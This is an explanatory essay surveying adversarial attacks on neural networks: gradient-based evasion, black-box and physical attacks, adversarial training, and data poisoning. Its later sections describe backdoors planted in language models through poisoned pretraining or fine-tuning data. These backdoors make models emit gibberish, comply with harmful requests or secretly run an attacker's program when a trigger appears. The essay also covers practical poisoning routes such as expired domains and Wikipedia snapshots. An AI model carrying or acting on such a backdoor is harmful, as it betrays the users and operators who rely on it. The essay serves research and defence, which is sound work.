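*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the size of a change. L∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input; the panda's 0.007 was an L∞ limit. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one differs. None of them perfectly matches how similar two pictures look to a person.

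### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the model's parameters can get a quick answer by treating the loss as a straight line. Near x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th input number. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ is at the limit and has the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method from the panda paper.

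A linear model with 10,000 input numbers multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the average size of a weight is 0.1 and an attacker changes each input by 0.007, always in the direction that pushes the score the same way, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.007 = 7. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the attack can lower a score of 3.5, which means 97% confidence in "panda", to −3.5, which means 3%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.07 if all the weights were equally large.

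Goodfellow and colleagues write this shift as εmn, where ε is the budget per input, m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with n, provided the weights don't shrink to compensate. The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear model, so no other attack within the budget can do better. Goodfellow's team trained a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

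A deep network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can fail to raise the loss. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016 taking many small steps instead and recomputing the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard test of a defence, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original input. Each step moves every input number slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The "projection" then brings any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

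The extra steps make the attack considerably stronger. Mądry's team used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, to test a network they had trained to resist such attacks. The network still classified 56.1% of the pictures correctly under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but only 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

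A search like this could get stuck at a mediocre answer. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs produced many different perturbed images with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture is reasonable but unproven, and it rests on experiments with small images.

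Carlini and Wagner's attack, published a year before PGD, returns to Szegedy's search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises the same kind of weighted sum,

size(δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the model is from answering t. Szegedy's team had used the ordinary loss for f. Carlini and Wagner argue that this is a poor choice, because the model's probability for t hardly responds to small changes near the original image and then responds very strongly further away. A c large enough to get the search moving is much too large later on, when the search should be keeping the change small.

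They used the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. They set f to the highest raw score among the other labels minus the score for t, or to zero once t is ahead. These scores change at a fairly steady rate as the input is altered, so a single value of c works throughout. In a test on handwritten digits with random target labels, the ordinary loss needed about a quarter more distortion than this formula, and three of the seven formulas they tried failed on about half of the digits.

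They then attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With a randomly chosen target label, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images, its repeated version on 99% and their own attack on 100%. Their attack's average L∞ change was 0.006, against 0.01 for the repeated version. This advantage under L∞ is modest, and the paper overstates it slightly by claiming that the new attacks always find closer adversarial examples. For the easiest target labels on CIFAR-10, the repeated gradient method needed a smaller change, 0.0078 against 0.0092. The improvement was much larger under L2 and L0, where the new attacks needed between a tenth and a half of the distortion of the best earlier ones. The attack also defeated defensive distillation, one of many defences that later attacks broke.

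### Why small changes work

Goodfellow's linear explanation is that deep networks, despite their many layers, respond to small changes roughly as the 10,000-input model does. The success of the fast gradient sign method supported this explanation, as did other experiments. When Goodfellow and his colleagues moved a picture of a 4 steadily along the attack direction, the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches, not the tiny scattered pockets that earlier researchers had speculated about. They also attacked a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

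The linear view also offers an explanation for transfer, since networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network and the deep network, the figure was only 54.3%.

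*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at the edges, and one can calculate exactly where a straight path through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If networks were as linear as the explanation requires, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and paths in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more boundaries than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation.

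I think that conclusion is too strong, because a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight.

Carlini and Wagner followed the straight path from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the raw score for the target label rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). Networks are roughly, though not exactly, linear over the distances that matter for these attacks. The linear explanation does not show why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

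*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these errors to the features a network learns. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. Some features are useful but not robust, because a small change to the input can make them point to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn these along with other useful features.

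"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes they imitate. The researchers chose a new label at random for each picture from CIFAR-10, then perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat" in the new training set, though any person would still see a dog. They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about what cats and the other classes look like to a network.

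One objection is that the perturbations might carry faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found a small amount of such leakage. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would have learned to match them with the wrong labels and done badly on normal photographs. The new network still got 43.7% right, which is hard to explain unless the data contains useful patterns that people can't see.

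Ilyas and colleagues also explain transfer this way. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. They acknowledge that not every adversarial example works like this. Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not transfer and that a new network cannot learn from, so some do seem to be bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the non-robust patterns are useful features at all.

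The linear and feature explanations are compatible, since the linear one describes how thousands of tiny changes add up and the feature one describes what they add up to. The relabelling experiments are the better evidence, in my view, because they could easily have failed.

### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

Attackers without the model's parameters can compute the gradient on a surrogate model and rely on the attack transferring, but how well this works depends on the target. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack their resistant CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attacker had its parameters and to 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy. An attack computed on a network of the same design with ordinary training lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, to 86.0%.

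If a service returns probabilities along with its labels, an attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. Brightening one pixel slightly and measuring the change in probability gives the slope for that pixel. A GoogLeNet input has 150,528 numbers, so estimating a single gradient this way would take at least that many queries. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once and infer the slopes from the combined effect.

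Other attacks need only the model's predicted label. The attacker starts from an image that the model classifies as something else and moves towards the original until the label changes, which locates the decision boundary. The attacker then tries slightly different directions to find one where the boundary is closer to the original. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. In their test on an ImageNet classifier, a newer attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries to get within an L∞ distance of 8/255.

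That looks like enormous progress for attackers, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the number of queries is the wrong measure of cost. Someone trying to get a banned image past a social network's filter pays almost nothing for an upload that the filter accepts. An upload that it flags may get the account suspended. They propose this cost instead:

cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

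where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger cost of being caught. Of the 328 queries that RayS made, the filter would have flagged 244. Half or more of the queries were flagged for every attack they tested.

Their improved attacks borrow from a puzzle about using only a few eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Repeated halving locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance in about ten queries, and the filter flags roughly half of them. An attacker who moves towards the boundary in small steps from the accepted side might need hundreds of queries, but only the last one gets flagged. Applied to RayS, this approach cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but required 2.1 to 3.4 times as many accepted ones. The trade-off was much worse for one L2 attack, where flagged queries fell by less than half while accepted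 ones rose at least 350-fold. That makes sense only if a flagged query harms the attacker about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

Even the improved RayS would trigger roughly a hundred flags for one ImageNet picture. A platform that suspends accounts after a few violations would stop an attacker long before that, unless the attacker had many accounts. The attack is possible in practice, since Debenedetti and colleagues evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with their version of RayS, but query counts from the literature make it look far easier than it is.

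An attacker can avoid most queries by finding a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many inputs. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of inputs while adding the same δ to each. Goodfellow's team had already noticed that perturbations carry over from one image to another, because the direction of the change matters more than the starting point. The attacker does the heavy computation once, in advance, which is useful for attacks on physical objects because nobody can recompute a sticker for every camera frame.

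### Stickers on a stop sign

A perturbation of 0.007 would be lost when printed and photographed in daylight with a cheap camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore designed visible changes that look like ordinary graffiti. Their method searches for one pattern that produces the chosen wrong label on average over many photographs of a sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, with brightness and cropping also varied artificially. A mask confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and a penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce.

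The team built two road-sign classifiers. One recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The team altered stop signs to try to make both classifiers mistake them for speed limit signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it from a car that started about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame.

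| Alteration | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed poster covering the stop sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

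The classifiers read the unaltered sign correctly, so the alterations caused the errors. The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within ten feet of the sign. Some successes were narrow. From five feet away at a 15-degree angle, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" 39% and "stop" 30%. The method also worked on household objects, where a sticker made Inception v3 classify a microwave as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

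These results do not show that stickers would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifiers, which they had built themselves, and left black-box attacks as an open question. The car drove along a straight track at no more than 20 miles per hour, and the classifier did not control its steering or brakes. The researchers also cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the art stickers made the American classifier give the intended label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For the German classifier, the rates were 60% and 100%.

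The cropping matters because a car's vision system has to find the sign before it can read it. Programs that do both are called detectors, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues replied within months that an improved version of their method could fool a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the signs. This requires access to the victim's camera, which is harder to get than access to a stop sign.

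### Robots and wasted computation

Recent work has moved to models that combine vision with language. A vision-language model reads pictures as well as text, and an attacker can slightly change each of a picture's many pixel values, as the linear example requires. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as an order to put a cup on a shelf, and return movements for a robot.

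*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses printed patches placed in the camera's view. The patches are designed to disrupt the match between the model's internal representations of the picture and the instruction, and to push the representation of the altered picture as far as possible from that of the clean one. Neither goal depends on the robot's movements, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or anything about the robot arm. In a simulator, the patches substantially raised the failure rate, and a defence proposed in the same paper reduced their effect.

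In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a ball with a computed surface pattern to disrupt robots, both real and simulated. Placing the ball within view reduced the average task success rates of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. In complex scenes, the rates fell to almost zero. The ball is plainly visible, but few people would suspect a patterned ball on a table. It also stays in view throughout the task, so it can disturb every movement the robot chooses, whereas an altered photograph causes one wrong label.

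Most of these attacks make the robot fail, much as an attack on a classifier might cause any wrong label. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the harder task of making the robot do something specific. It also cites attacks that freeze a robot's actions and patches that transfer between models. In under two years, researchers have repeated on robots much of what they did with image classifiers over a decade, and the attacks can now affect how a physical arm moves.

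Energy-latency attacks search for inputs that maximise a model's computation instead of its loss. Some chips save power by skipping multiplications by zero, and an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network reduces that saving. Attacks on language models are simpler. Each additional word of output takes more computation, so the attacker looks for an input that produces a very long answer. The answer may be correct, in which case a test of accuracy would not detect the attack.

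### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely studied defence is to generate altered inputs during training and train the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 by giving equal weight to the loss on normal digits and on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, which they recomputed as the network changed. The error rate on digits altered this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network also became slightly more accurate on unaltered digits.

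But a network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, networks trained on the one-step method had no resistance to PGD. They proposed to solve this problem instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. With the seven attack steps that Mądry's team used for CIFAR-10, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The method also needs a bigger network, since a small one trained this way gave the same answer to every input.

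The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures with ordinary training. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, somewhat lower accuracy on unaltered pictures is to be expected, because adversarial training stops the network from using patterns that predict the label. They also describe cases in which a network could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the trade-off does not apply to all data.

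RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress since then with a fixed combination of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ budget of 8/255 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. Accuracy under attack has risen about 30 percentage points since Mądry's network, and the true gain may be larger because AutoAttack is a tougher test than PGD alone. However, the newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's data date from 2024, so the figure is two years old. Researchers may have run out of affordable improvements or lost interest, as they apparently did with tabular models.

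Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models rarely say how accurate an ordinary model would be. The averages for each part of the leaderboard are as follows, with the gaps in percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images:

| Images and budget | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
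| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap to an ordinary model of similar design is the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also benefit from better designs and sometimes from far more training data. The estimate is still rough because about half of the comparisons use a related design rather than the same one. Among exact matches, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. A company choosing a model may care more about the gap to the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the leading adversarially trained model makes errors on 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model on 0.5%, so the company would accept about thirteen times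 as many everyday errors in return for protection from attacks it may never face.

The protection is also narrow. RobustBench describes its test as standardised, in contrast to adaptive evaluations, in which the attacker designs an attack for the particular defence, so its scores may be too high. Resisting small changes also does not make a model categorise images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined four robust ImageNet classifiers and 17 more from RobustBench. And the protection applies only to the budget used in training. The accuracy of Mądry's digit classifier, trained with ε at 0.3, dropped sharply soon after the budget passed that value. The stickers on the stop sign far exceeded a budget of 8/255, because they turned parts of the sign black or white.

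## Data poisoning and backdoors: attacks on what a model learns

Data poisoning can work where evasion is impossible. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't change what the competitor writes, but can send messages to people whose mail the filter trains on.

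### A problem with two levels

In evasion, the model's parameters θ stay fixed while the attacker searches for a harmful input. A poisoner chooses training data, and the parameters then depend on that choice:

choose P to maximise G(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P).

D is the clean training data, P is a limited set of poisoned examples, and L is the loss that the victim minimises in training. G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The victim solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P. To measure exactly how well one candidate P works, the attacker would have to train a whole model on it, whereas the panda attack needed only one gradient calculation.

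*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presents a shortcut for computing poisoned examples against one type of classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can, and only the training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where the boundary lies. The best boundary satisfies a known set of equations, which also show how it shifts when one training example moves slightly. The attacker can therefore calculate which way to move a poisoned example to raise the error, move it slightly in that direction, update the boundary and repeat.

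The exact calculation is infeasible for deep networks, and early failures led some researchers to conclude that they resist poisoning better than other models. *MetaPoison* (2020) showed that an approximation is enough. The attacker looks only a few training steps ahead, instead of following training to the end, and averages the results over many partly trained networks. The attack worked even when victims trained their networks from scratch.

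### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

In availability poisoning, G is the model's error on ordinary inputs. Biggio and his co-authors tested their method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In one run they labelled a 7 as "1" and used the gradient to alter the image until its lower stroke straightened like that of a 1. Adding one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show, far more than adding a randomly chosen mislabelled digit. But one image was about 1% of the training set, and the attacker knew all the others.

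Making a large language model worse overall by poisoning its pre-training data takes a lot of poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share r of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law, roughly C·rᵃ. In simple theory, a is 2, because training ends at a low point of the loss, where the slope is zero, and a small shift in the parameters raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the researchers explain with a model in which rare examples carry much of the information. This model gives exponents below 2, so small doses do more harm than the simple theory predicts, though the damage still shrinks steadily as the share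 of poison falls.

Targeted poisoning leaves ordinary accuracy alone and makes the model err on one chosen input. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues is also "clean-label", meaning that the poisoned examples carry labels a human expert would agree with. To make a classifier call a particular fish a dog, they start from a photograph b of a dog and search for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

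where t is the photograph of the fish and f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The second term keeps x looking like the dog, so a person labels it "dog". The first term moves the network's internal description of x next to that of the fish. When the victim retrains the final layer, the boundary has to shift to put x on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

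They tested this on a network whose earlier layers stayed fixed, as is common when a company adapts an existing model to a new task. One poisoned image among about 1,800 made the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack succeeded every time partly because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, and could fit every one of them. When the victim retrained all the layers, the early layers changed and moved the poisoned image's description back among the others of its class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

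A backdoor makes the model misbehave on any input that contains the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a victim who pays an outside company to train a network. They built a classifier that read American street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign. When the network was retrained for another task, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any sticker, because the network learns to respond to it, whereas the stop-sign stickers in the work on evasion had a pattern computed to exploit the classifier's existing weaknesses.

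### How outsiders get data into a training set

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One poisoning attack exploits the fact that many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can put any picture at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, and enough domains had expired by the day it came out that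 under $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison a model without changing the image captions. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, which aimed to make a filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some of the expired domains and logged the traffic without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

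The other method uses Wikipedia, where editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which in 2022 Wikipedia made twice a month by copying articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when this process would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterwards. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and 8.2% in the median of the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves and acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

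Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The publisher of a list can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and six of the collections now do so. But harmless changes to a file also break the match. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections before releasing it, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%.

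Expired domains and Wikipedia provide only a small part of the text that language models train on. Most of it comes from general web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether attackers could poison these crawls through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages into plain text, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated 0.13% of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training data.

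At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need roughly 6,300. Both estimates depend on the crawler visiting the pages, the sites accepting automated comments, and the developer filtering data as one open project does. Graf's team posted nothing on real websites. They also ruled out automatically placed ads as a route, because the ads' main content does not appear in the plain text extracted from crawled pages.

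### The 250-document study

In earlier experiments on pre-training, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), so 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Because bigger models train on more text, they seemed harder to poison.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double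 that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was a short fixed string resembling a tag in computer code. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to answer questions or refuse requests.

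The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step, so gibberish scores very high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also succeeded at every size with 500 documents, but failed with 100.

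A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the poisoned share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Equivalent to one token in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

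The largest model therefore learned the backdoor even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller than the smallest model's. This is likely because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't make the model unlearn its response to it.

Souly and colleagues then tested other backdoor behaviours and stages of training. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success rates were similar when 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned, as long as the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

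The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and it does little harm. The team did not put its poisoned pre-trained models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the team kept training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The team tried only three quantities of poisoned documents, so it could establish only that the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

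### Whether the number holds for other attacks

In 2026 several groups tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this idea for fine-tuning. Its backdoor was meant to make an agent secretly use one of its tools when it met a trigger. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most attempts worked. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the study by Souly's team, so this is a weaker test of whether the share matters.

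*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poison. At the same 40% share of poisoned examples, a training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on only the 5,000 poisoned lists did not have this effect.

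They explain the result with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so either could account for the German, and training tends to link it to the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task, which leaves the name. The same thing happened in an image classifier. The team gave it 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". It then classified 9.8% of patched test digits of other kinds as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without patches raised that to 60.5%.

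In these results, the number of poisoned examples seems to determine whether an attack works when each example openly shows the trigger followed by the behaviour. When the examples only hint at the behaviour, the model has to infer what the hint is linked to, and the surrounding clean data can matter as much as the number of poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned documents required also rises steeply with the difficulty of the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Unlike Souly's team, they put their models through three further rounds of clean training to turn them into working agents. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. In a single run with 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command at least once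 in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts.

With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or roughly half a million documents, the result depended heavily on the trigger. A rare string of punctuation marks worked on 10.5% of prompts, while any folder path containing a certain company's name worked on 92.7%. The average chance on a single try was lower, at 1.8% for the punctuation and 50.9% for the folder path, but an attacker who can wait for many users needs only one success. The folder trigger is also more dangerous because the company's own computers are full of such paths, so the attacker doesn't have to get a strange string in front of the agent.

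Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poisoned text. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command worked on only 3.2% of prompts with the folder trigger. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a model's response habits more easily than it corrects its beliefs.

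### Survival through later training

Whether clean training removes a backdoor probably depends on whether the training covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%, but a round of clean preference training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, then deactivated the backdoor. In Hu's experiments, the same kind of training only reduced the folder trigger's success rate from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both groups took their preference data from the same collection of harmless and harmful answers, which is directly relevant to refusals but has almost nothing to do with running commands on a computer.

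The evidence on model size is mixed too. In Hu's tests of the folder trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model (600 million parameters) to 92.7% for the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than one with 1.5 billion. But Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning faded faster in larger models. Their poisoned comments praised one brand over a rival, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

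The two findings are compatible if larger models are better at learning from whatever they are trained on. Clean fine-tuning data includes many ordinary questions, which would remove a general bias, but nothing that contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. Nobody has tested this directly, and all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

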